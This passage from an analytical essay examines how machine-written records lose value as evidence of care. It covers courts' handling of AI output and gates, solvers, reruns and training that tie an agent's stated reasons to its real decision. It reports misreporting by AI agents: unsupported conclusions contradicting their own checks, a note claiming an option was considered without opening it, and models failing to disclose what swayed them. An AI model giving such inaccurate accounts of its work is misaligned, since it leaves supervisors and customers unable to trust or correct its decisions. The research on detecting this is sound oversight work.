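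These are anecdotes from anonymous participants. Each round of submission and review costs the insurer $40–50 and the provider $20–30, so three extra rounds would cost the two sides $180–240 together, unless automation made each round much cheaper. PHTI found no evidence yet that automation had lowered the average cost per claim once the price of the software was included.

Hospitals may also add detail without knowing whether it will help. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* quotes Stacie Sutter, an executive at a medical billing company, who says insurers' software selects which requests go to a clinician for closer review. Providers write longer justifications to avoid that review, but insurers keep the criteria secret and sometimes change them. A fuller justification may show only that the hospital has guessed the criteria.

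Patients have the most to gain from writing that costs little. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* reports that fewer than 1% of patients appeal denied claims, and Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* attributes this partly to letters that patients find hard to understand. Services now write an appeal for about $40 or $50, according to PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*.

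Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. If only ten patients appeal and eight of them are right, an appeal is strong evidence of a mistake. If all 1,000 appeal, only one in five is right, and the insurer learns nothing from an appeal alone. But 192 more wrongly denied patients now have a chance of getting the care they were owed. The effort needed to appeal made appeals informative, but it also kept most of these patients from appealing.

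Whether they get that care depends on how the insurer reads the appeals. A reviewer who looked up the test results in each appeal could still find the 200 mistakes. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* notes that insurers have not published the data needed to tell whether AI makes their decisions better or worse.

### Too many reports

Records can also lose value even when nobody lies or exaggerates. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, who use the reports to choose whom to investigate. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models what happens when the state fines banks for failing to report money laundering. The bank can't be sure which transactions are criminal. If the fine is small, it reports only the most suspicious ones. As the fine grows, it reports more of the doubtful ones too, to avoid the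 risk of a penalty. Each report may be accurate, but investigators can no longer tell which transactions seriously worried the bank.

Suppose banks file 1,000 reports, of which 100 concern real crimes, and investigators have time for 500. If they choose at random, they would find about 50 crimes. If a higher fine leads banks to file 10,000 reports, of which 110 concern real crimes, the same investigators would find five or six. Investigators would therefore catch more criminals under the lower fine, even though banks would report fewer of them.

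More reporting doesn't always have this effect. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities followed it up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Some of these banks had probably been reporting too little.

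Neither study covers reports drafted by AI. In Takáts's model, a bank that could draft a report for almost nothing would have even less reason to hold back a doubtful one, so the same fine would produce more reports. A good drafting tool might still help investigators by setting out the accounts, dates and amounts in a consistent, searchable form. The outcome would probably depend on whether a bank used the tool to explain its suspicions better or to file reports about everything.

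A firm could create the same problem by making its agent flag every possible concern. When told to look for hints, Mehta's models often reported ones that weren't there. A principal who received a warning about most annuity exchanges would soon stop reading the warnings.

### What a cheap record can still do

One reply to the argument is that human records were never as informative as the example assumes, because they include copied notes and nonsense reasons. If 80% of unsound decisions already had convincing human records, the original ratio was only 1.19, and a convincing record raised confidence from 90% to 91.4%. Rationales written by a model could then reduce the records' value as evidence only slightly.

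This reply limits the loss but doesn't remove it. Freelancers' proposals were short and often hurried, yet they predicted who would finish the job. Human records could also contain more information than their quality suggests, if careless people tend to write careless notes. A firm could test this by having experts judge a sample of old decisions from the underlying facts, then comparing the notes on sound decisions with those on unsound ones. It should do this before an agent starts writing the notes, because afterwards there may be no human notes to compare.

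When records take little effort to write, organizations can also keep them for decisions that often had none, such as a broker's ordinary share recommendations or a hospital's reviews of unusual disclosure requests. Dai and colleagues point out that busy doctors often omit long-standing conditions from their notes. In the example, if only 60% of sound decisions had a convincing record, and a model raised this to 95% without changing the 30% for unsound ones, the ratio of the two rates would rise from 2 to 3.17. A scribe that works from a recording is more likely to produce this improvement than an agent that composes its own reasons. To avoid overloading reviewers, a firm could store routine notes and search them only when a question arises.

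The most important reply is that a reviewer can check specific facts. Suppose a supervisor compares each annuity note with the chat log to see whether the customer asked for a guaranteed income. If 98% of sound decisions pass this check and 40% of unsound ones do, passing has a likelihood ratio of 2.45 and raises confidence that a decision was sound from 90% to 95.7%. This recovers most of the evidence that fluent prose no longer provides. The ratio depends on how hard it is to fake the chat log, so it doesn't fall when notes become easier to write. AI can make the checking easier too.

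The check fails if the source is missing or if the same model wrote it. Trilliant Health argues that scribes make bills easier to audit because they create a record of every visit, and Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. But the health network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps its recordings for only 30 days, so an insurer that disputed a bill two months later might have nothing to compare with the note. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warns in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts at all.

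An agent could list the customer's income, age and savings correctly and still give the surrender charge too little weight. A supervisor can use those facts to rule out some bad decisions, but must still judge whether the recommendation follows from them.

A record can be useful even if its quality is no evidence of care. An investigator can still use the signature to identify who accepted the annuity exchange, and the log to rerun the agent's decision. The stated reasons also commit the firm to an explanation. If the recorded reason was that $75,000 would cover emergencies, the firm can't easily claim later that it had expected the customer to borrow. How courts would treat such a record is a separate question.

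A signature doesn't prove that anyone thought about the decision, though. Doctors in the study by Aslim and colleagues accepted 80–90% of the scribe's text unchanged. The drafts may have been good, but an outsider can't tell whether the doctors read them carefully. When a model does the writing, professionals also lose any benefit of having to stop and think.

The functions of documentation therefore fare differently when a model writes the record:

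| Function | Effect of cheap machine writing |
|---|---|
| Showing care through the quality of the writing | Largely lost, unless tests show that the agent writes worse notes for unsound decisions |
| Identifying weak decisions by their poor notes | Largely lost |
| Making a human decision-maker think | Lost if the person only signs |
| Stating facts that a reviewer can check | Survives if an independent source exists and the firm keeps it |
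| Covering decisions that had no record | Improves, though reviewers can't read everything |
| Establishing who is responsible | Survives if a named person or firm accepts responsibility |
| Reconstructing the decision | Survives if the firm keeps the logs, the inputs and a working copy of the model |

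## How courts and tribunals would treat a machine-written record

Suppose the 71-year-old customer brings a claim against the brokerage two years after the annuity exchange, and the firm offers the agent's note in its defence. Whoever hears the claim must decide whether to consider the note at all (admissibility) and, if so, how far to believe it (weight). Under US evidence rules, a note written by a machine may be easier to admit than one written by a broker, but a judge or jury could still give it little weight.

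Most customers' claims against brokers go to FINRA arbitration, where the arbitrators don't have to follow the rules of evidence, so the two sides would argue mainly about how much weight to give the record. Admissibility matters more in court, for example in a lawsuit over medical treatment.

### Why courts admit ordinary business records

The rule against hearsay generally excludes a statement made outside the courtroom if a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true. The main objection to such a statement is that nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. The drafters' note in the United States Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) lists perception, memory and narration as factors in evaluating a witness. A lawyer cross-examining a broker could ask whether the broker misread the prospectus, forgot what the customer wanted or described it badly.

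Business and medical records are an exception. *§ 33.10 Business Records*, part of a legal treatise, quotes the drafters' reasons for trusting them: businesses check their records systematically, make them regularly enough to form habits of precision, rely on them, and employ people whose job includes keeping them accurate. The exception is in paragraph 6 of the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 803. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* (2018), and it covers opinions and diagnoses as well as events. It has five conditions:

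1. Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information in it, at or near the time.
2. The organisation kept the record in the course of a regular activity.
3. Making such records was a regular practice of that activity.
4. A records custodian or other qualified person confirms all this, in testimony or by certificate.
5. The opponent does not show that the source or the method of preparation makes the record untrustworthy.

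An agent's note easily meets the condition on timing if the software stores it with the recommendation, whereas a broker might not write up Tuesday's meeting until Friday. The note also counts as regular practice if the agent writes one for every recommendation, and a records manager could certify that the agent does this.

The customer might object that the firm keeps such notes mainly to defend itself. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court excluded a railway's accident report because such reports were mainly useful in litigation, not in running a railway, even though the company collected them routinely. The brokerage could fairly answer that its principal used the note to decide whether to approve the exchange.

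Identifying "someone with knowledge" is harder. The customer knew what they had asked for, but the exception normally covers only people who report information as part of their work. That limit matters little here, because another rule lets the firm use the customer's own statements against them. But no person watched the agent weigh the guaranteed income against the fees. The broker who signed the note could adopt its reasoning, though a broker who only skimmed it would know little about how the agent reached its recommendation.

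An AI scribe's note fits the exception better, because the doctor who signs it was in the room. The patient's lawyer could still argue that the note is untrustworthy if the doctor habitually signed drafts without reading them.

### Whether a model makes statements at all

The firm may not need the exception, because the hearsay rule covers only statements by a person. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man charged with re-entering the United States illegally disputed which side of the Mexican border he had been on. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a marker at the GPS coordinates of his arrest. The appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed and labelled it without human intervention. *§ 31.04. "Declarant" Defined* explains that the rule doesn't apply to radar or tracking dogs either, and that it is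 better for courts to treat doubts about their reliability as questions of scientific proof.

If courts treated an agent's note the same way, the customer could not have it excluded as hearsay for being late, irregular or written with litigation in mind. The note would mainly have to be relevant and authentic, without meeting the conditions above that apply to a broker's note.

The standard for authenticity is low. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, describes a 2025 mail theft case in which a woman had posted an Apple AirTag to her own home and tracked it to the defendant's. She couldn't explain how the device worked, but the court accepted the AirTag evidence because she had tested the device by posting it to her brother. In another 2025 case, however, a court refused to admit spreadsheets of decrypted messages because the prosecution's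 certificate showed only that someone had copied them from a storage device. Similarly, the hash in the specimen record shows that nobody has altered the note, but not that the agent's reasons are true.

A language model also differs from Google Earth in a way that weakens this argument. Google Earth places a marker by a fixed calculation that anyone can repeat. When an agent writes that a guarantee outweighs $2,640 a year in extra fees, it gives the kind of opinion an adviser would give. Its note may also repeat people's statements, which remain hearsay if the firm offers them to prove they are true. A judge might therefore have to rule separately on the log, the customer's words and the model's reasoning. Courts have not settled how the hearsay rule applies to the reasoning.

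*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) concludes that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Andrea Roth, the law professor who wrote *Machine Testimony* (2017), told the committee that many AI systems can be cross-examined in the sense that they answer questions. But if a model has no memory of the decision, questioning it would mostly test how well it reads the file.

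Whether the note is hearsay also depends on why the firm offers it. The firm can offer it as something the principal read, to show what the principal knew before approving the exchange. That use isn't hearsay, whether a person or a machine wrote the note, but it wouldn't prove that $75,000 was enough for emergencies. If the customer offers the note against the firm, the firm will probably have trouble excluding it as hearsay, because a party can generally use its opponent's statements as evidence.

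### Proposed Rule 707

Under Rule 702, a federal judge must find an expert's methods reliable before the jury hears the expert's opinion. A party might avoid that check by presenting a machine's conclusion without an expert. The committee proposed Rule 707 to prevent this, and the federal judiciary published it for comment in August 2025. The rule would apply to "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Such evidence would have to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments.

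The committee had voted 8–1 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Of the 59 public comments that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules summarised, three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

The American Civil Liberties Union supported it because prosecutors often present the output of investigative tools through police officers who don't know how the tools work. Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a professor, wrote that parties often call the wrong witness to vouch for technical evidence.

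Many opponents thought "machine-generated" could cover almost anything, including text messages and health records. Others worried about the cost of proving that routine software works. The Justice Department saw no demonstrated need for the rule. Some critics instead worried that it would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, replied that the existing rules already allow this and that the proposal would make it harder.

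The Justice Department's letter gave an example close to the annuity note. Modern accounting software produces reports and "AI-assisted classifications of transactions", which the department regards as business records that need no expert. A brokerage could argue that its agent's notes are also routine records. On Capra's reading, the rule would not cover the list of documents the agent opened, because a list isn't an opinion. If the firm offered the note to prove that the exchange suited the customer, the rule would probably cover the agent's conclusion, because a court would normally expect that opinion to come from an expert.

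In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover only artificial intelligence. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would have to notify the other side in advance. Under the explanatory note, judges should consider which records the system keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually find it unreliable, unless an expert shows how the system was trained and that it has a low error rate, for example through validation studies.

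A firm could easily measure how often an agent miscalculates a surrender charge, but unsuitable advice is much harder to measure because competent advisers disagree about borderline cases. The firm could have a panel of experts judge a sample of the agent's recommendations, but it would have to report how often the experts disagreed with each other.

The firm also could not rely on the agent's own note to explain the process. Jurs and DeVito, whose article the committee's papers quote, argue that an explanation should be faithful to what the system did. They describe an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses but was detecting a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures. The "preferred" mark in the annuity example could work similarly.

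Rule 707 is not law, and its prospects have worsened. The committee delayed publishing the revised draft until it had consulted technical experts. At the October 2026 consultation, panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). In November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

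Ontario is closer to adopting rules. Its Civil Rules Committee has asked the province's attorney general to approve rules under which parties would disclose the AI system, training methods and prompts behind AI-generated evidence, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). The Toronto Lawyers' Association argued during the consultation that existing law could already handle such evidence. A brokerage there might be able to name its agent and hand over the prompts, but not describe how another company trained the model.

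### Reasons composed after the event

US courts distrust reasons that a government agency first gives after its decision. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the SEC had denied a utility company's managers the profit on shares they bought during its reorganisation. The SEC relied on principles of fairness that it believed courts had established, but the Supreme Court found that the earlier court decisions did not support the order. The SEC also defended the order by citing its own experience with reorganisations. The Court refused to consider that reason because the SEC had not based the order on it. The case went back to the SEC, which reached the same result for properly stated reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

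The *Chenery* principle therefore lets an agency reach the same decision again, but requires it to do the reasoning itself when it decides, rather than have its lawyers supply a better argument in court.

*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020) is a closer parallel to an explanation that a model generates on request. In September 2017, the department ended a programme that protected some young immigrants from deportation. Nine months later, a new secretary wrote a memo with further reasons. The Supreme Court held that the department could elaborate on its original grounds or make a new decision, but not add new grounds for the old one.

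Suppose the customer's lawyer asks why the agent did not suggest exchanging only half the old annuity. If the stored note mentions that option, the agent could explain the entry further, but otherwise any reason it gives would be a new one. The firm could rerun the agent and call the result a new decision, but by then the customer would have given up the old contract.

A note written at the time would meet the objection in *Chenery* even if it misstated the agent's reasoning. Courts seldom investigate what officials were really thinking, but they have rejected a stated reason when other evidence contradicted it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court found this reason contrived, because internal documents showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question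 before he looked for a justification. An agent's reasoning trace could contradict its note in the same way, if the firm had kept the trace.

*Chenery* binds government agencies, not brokerages. Even in Medicare, officials who hear later appeals decide the case afresh, so a court would review their reasons rather than a WISeR vendor's first letter. Some courts apply a similar principle to private insurers that run employers' benefit plans. In *Collier v. Lincoln Life* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that a trial judge could not uphold an insurer's denial of disability benefits on grounds the insurer had not given at the time.

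Backdating a new explanation would be more serious than offering it late. The committee has a working draft of a separate rule on evidence fabricated with generative AI. Under that draft, if the customer produced enough evidence that the firm had generated the note after the complaint, the firm would have to prove that the note was more likely than not authentic.

### Lawsuits over coverage algorithms and AI-written notes

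Some of the best-known lawsuits are about who made a decision, not whether a model's stated reasons are admissible. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, families allege that the insurer replaced doctors' judgment with nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. The judge reasoned that a court could decide those claims by checking whether UnitedHealth had kept its written promise that clinical staff or doctors would make the decisions.

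A denial letter would be weak evidence on that question, because it could describe the patient accurately no matter who made the decision. The families would learn more from internal instructions and from records of how often staff departed from the estimate and how long they spent on each case. They can seek these documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

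Time records are central to a similar lawsuit against Cigna. The plaintiffs allege that its doctors signed denials in batches after software had flagged the claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes that account, and a federal judge in California let part of the case continue in March 2025. If the figure is right, the doctors could not have read the charts, however good the reasons in the denial letters were.

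In November 2025, a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that it had used an AI scribe to record his appointment without his consent. He says his medical record falsely stated that he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it. If he is right, the statement could be standard text that appears whether or not anyone asks the patient. The recording would be much better evidence of what the doctor said than the note, if it covered the start of the appointment and somebody kept it.

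### How much weight an admitted note would carry

Once a note is in evidence, the other side can attack its reliability with test results, expert testimony or a contradiction. Furman suggests that an opponent might also use an AI system's inconsistent outputs, much as lawyers use a witness's earlier statements. In the annuity case, the customer's lawyer could show that the agent advised keeping the old contract when an engineer reran the case without the "preferred" mark. The firm could reply that the advice changed by chance, unless the engineer had rerun the case enough times to rule that out.

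A missing prompt can also count against the party that relied on the AI. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a calculation of damages but couldn't recall the prompt or identify Copilot's sources. The New York court entered the same prompt into Copilot several times and got a different figure each time. It found no evidence that Copilot was reliable and did not trust the expert's calculations. By contrast, the engineer in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025) had used ChatGPT to confirm conclusions he had already reached through his own analysis, so a federal court allowed him to testify.

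A broker who had compared the two contracts before reading the agent's note could testify to that comparison and answer questions about it. If the broker had only signed the note, the brokerage would have to defend the agent's reasoning with logs and tests. The committee's draft suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

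## Ways to tie the record to the decision

A court or a supervisor could rely more on an agent's note if something besides the agent's own words connected the note to the recommendation. A firm can use software to block any action that the recorded findings don't support, or test the stated reasons afterwards by rerunning the decision. Developers can also train models to report more accurately what influenced them.

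### Making the record a condition of acting

An agent that decides first can write any rationale afterward. Some designs prevent this by having a separate program keep the record and block any action until the record contains the required findings.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes Agentic Redux, a design of this kind for healthcare billing. Several agents each see part of the data and can only propose changes. A supervising program sees all the data, checks each proposal against rules that must always hold, and approves it, rejects it or passes it to a person. For each decision, the program adds one entry to a ledger whose entries nobody can edit. If it rejects a proposal, the entry includes the rule that the proposal would have broken.

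Sterling's example is Arizona's limit on drug tests. The state's health programme covers three detailed tests in 90 days for a patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive result, and one a week for a patient who tested positive in the past 30 days. Suppose a patient in the first group has a negative detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March a cheaper screening test detects opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test the same day. A billing agent that didn't have the screening result would count this as the second of three covered tests. But the positive screen has moved the patient to the weekly limit, and the 23 March test has already used that week's allowance, so the state won't pay. The supervising program has both facts and can reject the claim.

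Sterling proves that no series of proposals can break a listed rule, even if the agents hallucinate or are manipulated. The proof assumes the starting data satisfy the rules. It doesn't cover rules that misstate the real policy or outside facts that enter the system incorrectly, and a human supervisor can still approve a violation. Real software also has bugs, so Sterling recommends another layer of monitoring.

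When the program rejects a claim, the reason in the ledger is faithful because the program only tested the rule. The ledger doesn't show why an agent made the proposal.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, measured how much such a gate helps. Their system works as follows:

1. Before looking at any evidence, it fixes the combinations of checks that would justify each conclusion.
2. A program separate from the agent records the result of every check.
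3. The program blocks any conclusion that lacks a complete combination.
4. It tells the agent which remaining checks could support a stronger conclusion, and can run them itself if the agent stops early.
5. Fixed templates turn the result into an answer, so the agent adds no prose of its own.

The researchers tested it on 480 tasks built from public records of software flaws, clinical trials, drug recalls and company filings. Stronger conclusions score higher if the records support them. The highest possible average was 59.2.

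| System | Unsupported conclusions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that saw the requirements and its own results | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| Gate only | 0% | 30.1 |
| Gate and guidance | 0% | 45.5 |
| Gate, guidance and automatic completion | 0% | 59.2 |

The agent without a gate reported 67 conclusions that its own recorded checks had ruled out, so showing an agent the rules is not enough to make it follow them. But the zeros with the gate were guaranteed, because the researchers graded the answers by the same rules that the gate enforced. When a language model had to judge passages of text instead, PRIME reported unsupported conclusions in 4.6% of 240 tasks, about the same as the 4.2% without a gate. Requiring a second judgment to agree cut PRIME's rate to 0.8% and added about 1.2 model calls per task.

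Mistakes in the rules also get through. Khosravi and Huo had a model turn a US regulation on reporting clinical trial results into a set of checks. The checks omitted some deadline extensions, and 55 of the 70 unsupported conclusions involved trials that had filed for one. In a comparison on 600 trials, the agent without a gate made no unsupported claims, but it often drew weaker conclusions than the records supported. PRIME with automatic completion made unsupported claims for 3.2% of trials.

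A brokerage could use such a gate to stop its agent from claiming to have considered an immediate annuity without opening a quote for one, as the agent did in the specimen note. But no program can look up whether the guarantee outweighs the fees. A person or a model would have to enter that judgment, and the gate would accept it. An agent that favoured the new contract because of the "preferred" mark could also complete every check and pass, because the gate ensures that grounds for the recommendation exist but not that the agent based its recommendation on them.

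Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Khosravi and Huo accept that an ordinary script is a viable alternative to an agent when the evidence is always in known fields.

### Letting a solver decide

VERDICT, the clinical trial matcher in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, goes further by having a logic solver make the decision instead of the language model. The model translates the trial's criteria into formal conditions and looks for the matching facts in the patient's record, marking each as observed, assumed under a written policy, or unknown. The solver then decides whether the patient is eligible, and a second solver finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision. The model turns these results into a readable rationale.

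This didn't make the decisions less accurate. On 363 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT scored 0.828 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken matches. The best competing system using the same model scored 0.776. A clinician who didn't know which system had written each rationale preferred VERDICT's in 24 of 32 comparisons with two competing systems, preferred the other system's in three and called five ties. That is encouraging, but the sample was small and only one clinician judged it.

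The researchers looked for the cause of each of the 59 disagreements between VERDICT and the official answers. Only ten came from misreading the text, while 31 came from how VERDICT filled in missing information. Rival systems handled missing information less consistently. Even when the researchers worked out what the written policy implied for each missing fact, the rivals' final decisions followed the policy in only 71–81% of cases.

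The same researchers devised a test that can score the rationales of any matching system. They edited the records of patients a system had rejected so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer applied, then ran the system again. The rival systems reversed their decisions in 26.6–65.0% of cases. A clinician checked a sample of the edits and found about 80% valid. If none of the invalid edits had changed a decision, the best rival's rate on valid edits would be about 81%. A system can also fail this test by giving one true reason for rejection and omitting another.

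VERDICT passes by construction once the facts are in formal terms, but the model can still misread a patient's chart. The patients were also invented, and real records are much messier.

Stated reasons matter most to people who act on them. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested explanations of denied requests by making exactly the changes they advised. The changes advised by three small models led to approval in only 17–21% of cases, but the rate rose to 30–69% when the prompt gave the models the smallest change that would work. A patient who followed inadequate advice could go through weeks of physiotherapy and be refused again.

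To use a solver for the annuity exchange, the brokerage would need a formula for when a guaranteed income is worth its cost. It could write one, but that would replace the standard with a rule.

### Rerunning the annuity decision

A reviewer can rerun a stored decision without a formula. Suppose the agent wrote that the customer's low need for ready cash was decisive. The reviewer reverses that fact before the rerun, so that the customer has $5,000 in savings and a care home to pay for within two years. The reviewer has to change every document that mentions the savings, including the chat, or the agent will be responding to a contradictory file.

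The reviewer runs the original case 20 times, and the agent recommends the exchange every time. When the reviewer reverses the fact, the agent still recommends the exchange in 19 of 20 runs.

The low need for cash was therefore not decisive, since most of the altered runs would otherwise have produced the opposite recommendation. At the usual 95% confidence level, the agent would recommend the exchange to the altered customer at least 75% of the time. The one different answer is weak evidence that the change had any effect. With 20 runs of each version, the count would have to fall from 20 to 15 before chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in twenty.

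The original advice may still be sound, since the real customer did have savings. The result also does not show what led the agent to give that advice. The wish for a guaranteed income may have been enough by itself, or the "preferred" mark may have been. The reviewer would have to edit each separately to find out.

Repeated runs account for the randomness in a model's output. Turning that randomness off doesn't guarantee identical answers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches, and the result can depend on which other requests are in the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats this as an engineering problem that developers can solve, though with some loss of speed. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), such variation matters most when the model gives a word a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. So close decisions are probably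 the hardest to reproduce.

Another option is to keep the random choices fixed. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how to change the input and reuse the random numbers behind the original answer, and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the technique to student writing. For the annuity, this method would estimate what the agent would have written on that occasion, whereas repeated runs measure its general tendency. But it requires control over how the model picks words, which a brokerage that rents a model usually won't have.

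Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, measured how consistently agents handle invented financial cases. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 82% of 50 compliance alerts, and Gemini Flash did so on 68%. Both models are now old, and the figures depend on the number of runs. An agent that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will give the same answer across three runs 73% of the time, but across eight runs only 43% of the time.

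An agent can also make the same decision in every run but act differently. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, Sonnet quarantined a record with a negative trade price in all three runs, but it also called the tool that alerts a person in only one of them. A reviewer of the annuity case should therefore compare which documents the agent opened in each run, as well as what it recommended.

The rerun needs the stored inputs, because a fee or prospectus that has changed since the decision could alter the advice by itself. Even a complete set may not be enough, because an agent given a file with less cash might request an immediate annuity quote that it never opened the first time, and the firm would have no stored reply. Khatchadourian recommends deciding beforehand how to handle such requests. Logs can also be wrong. In Khatchadourian's study, they listed a randomness setting of zero for Claude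 models, although the software had never sent Claude that setting.

The reviewer also needs the same model version, because a newer version would show only how that version decides. *NovaFabric* (2026) distinguishes between running a live model again and reconstructing an earlier run from saved responses. Reconstruction can confirm what the agent did, but the reviewer has to run the model again to test why, because saved responses stay the same whatever the reviewer changes.

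The computing is cheap, so most of the expense comes from preserving the files, keeping the old model available and paying someone to edit cases convincingly.

### Training models to report their influences

A supervisor would need fewer reruns if the agent's own account were more reliable. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers reported training models to write a separate "confession" after the main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that the models were rewarded for honest confessions regardless of how well they had done the task, and that the confessions rarely missed misbehaviour. That paper's own method puts the honest reporter in an add-on that stays off while the model answers, so training the reporter can't change the answers.

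An agent that follows a "preferred" mark may not classify that as misbehaviour, so it could write an honest confession that omits the mark. Other researchers have therefore trained models to report ordinary influences on their decisions.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave two OpenAI models random preferences by training them on the choices of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, might care a lot about ceiling height when choosing a flat and dislike natural light. The training data never stated these preferences. When the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature, the answers correlated at about 0.5 with the weights implied by their choices. Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlation to about 0.75 for the other half. The models couldn't have guessed such arbitrary preferences from common sense,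 so the reports contained some self-knowledge.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) added a word or phrase to a question and rewarded the model for mentioning it only if it had changed the answer. For two small models, the correlation between how much the added text influenced the answer and whether the model mentioned it rose from near zero to as high as 0.66. The skill carried over to new questions but only weakly to other kinds of influence, so a model trained on random inserted words might still not disclose that it had followed a user's opinion.

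In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) first tested existing models. They gave eleven frontier models questions with a user's suggested answer and asked what their own answers had relied on. When the suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models reported relying on it in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also reported relying on 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

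They then trained smaller models with CREDIT, which reruns each question four times without the suggestion to see whether it mattered, then corrects the line in which the model states what it relied on. For an 8-billion-parameter model, balanced accuracy (the average success rate on suggestions that mattered and ones that didn't) rose from 0.49, no better than guessing, to 0.86. When they instead trained the model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning trace, balanced accuracy in the final answer stayed at chance.

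A supervisor who thought there was a 50% chance that a suggestion had swayed the trained model could lower that estimate to about 14% if the model reported no influence. But across all the kinds of information tested, the model was still wrong about one time in six. It did much worse with notes in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than with tool results, scoring 0.63 compared with 0.84. A brokerage would get less reliable reports if it put its product preferences in the agent's standing instructions than if the agent had to look them up with a tool.

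Zhou and colleagues recommend using such reports in addition to reruns. They also warn that the same data could train a model to conceal what influenced it. A firm that buys a commercial model mostly depends on the developer to do this training properly.

### Sorting the rules by what software can check

Many duties combine facts with judgment. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, software can compare the dates, but somebody has to decide whether a conflict is material. Splitting the duty this way lets reviewers spend their time on materiality. But the split can be wrong, especially if a language model makes it.

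In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) used four models to sort 832 conditions into those that a fixed check could settle and those that need judgment. The models' labels matched almost perfectly on obvious cases, but much less on conditions from the EU's AI Act and FINRA guidance. Of 231 such conditions, GPT-4o classified 41 as checkable, while Llama-3.1-70B classified 145 that way.

GPT-4o misclassified only 1% of the judgment-based conditions in the regulations as checkable, but 71% of those in the rules of a working credit agent, the highest rate of the four models. All four made this mistake more often on the agent's rules than on the regulations. It is more dangerous than the reverse mistake because the software then approves something nobody has assessed, without alerting a reviewer.

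The credit agent's rules covered only 73 conditions, of which 24 needed judgment, so the percentages are rough. Most of these models are also old, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added misclassified even more of the judgment-based conditions. More detailed instructions made the models agree more often about the regulations, but where the instructions produced new agreement, the models were right only 57.7% of the time.

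Rhodes proposes a remedy called COVER. It first selects the conditions that several models all label as checkable. Software then tests a check for each condition. The check must read only fields that the agent can't write, and its result must change when those fields change but stay the same when the record is reworded. For example, a rule might forbid the agent to log a customer's consent unless the customer gave it. A check that only looked for "consent logged" would fail the first requirement, because the agent writes that entry itself.

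On the credit agent's rules, COVER automated 20 conditions, three of them wrongly. Unanimous agreement among the models would have automated 41, seven of them wrongly. The error rates were about the same, so COVER made fewer mistakes mainly because it automated less.

People can avoid much of this problem by sorting the rules for a single product themselves. A compliance team could go through Rule 2330 in an afternoon. Software can check the surrender charge, the inquiry about exchanges in the past 36 months and the principal's deadline, but a person has to judge whether the customer would benefit from the guarantee. Rhodes's warning applies more to agents that face thousands of conditions nobody has sorted beforehand.

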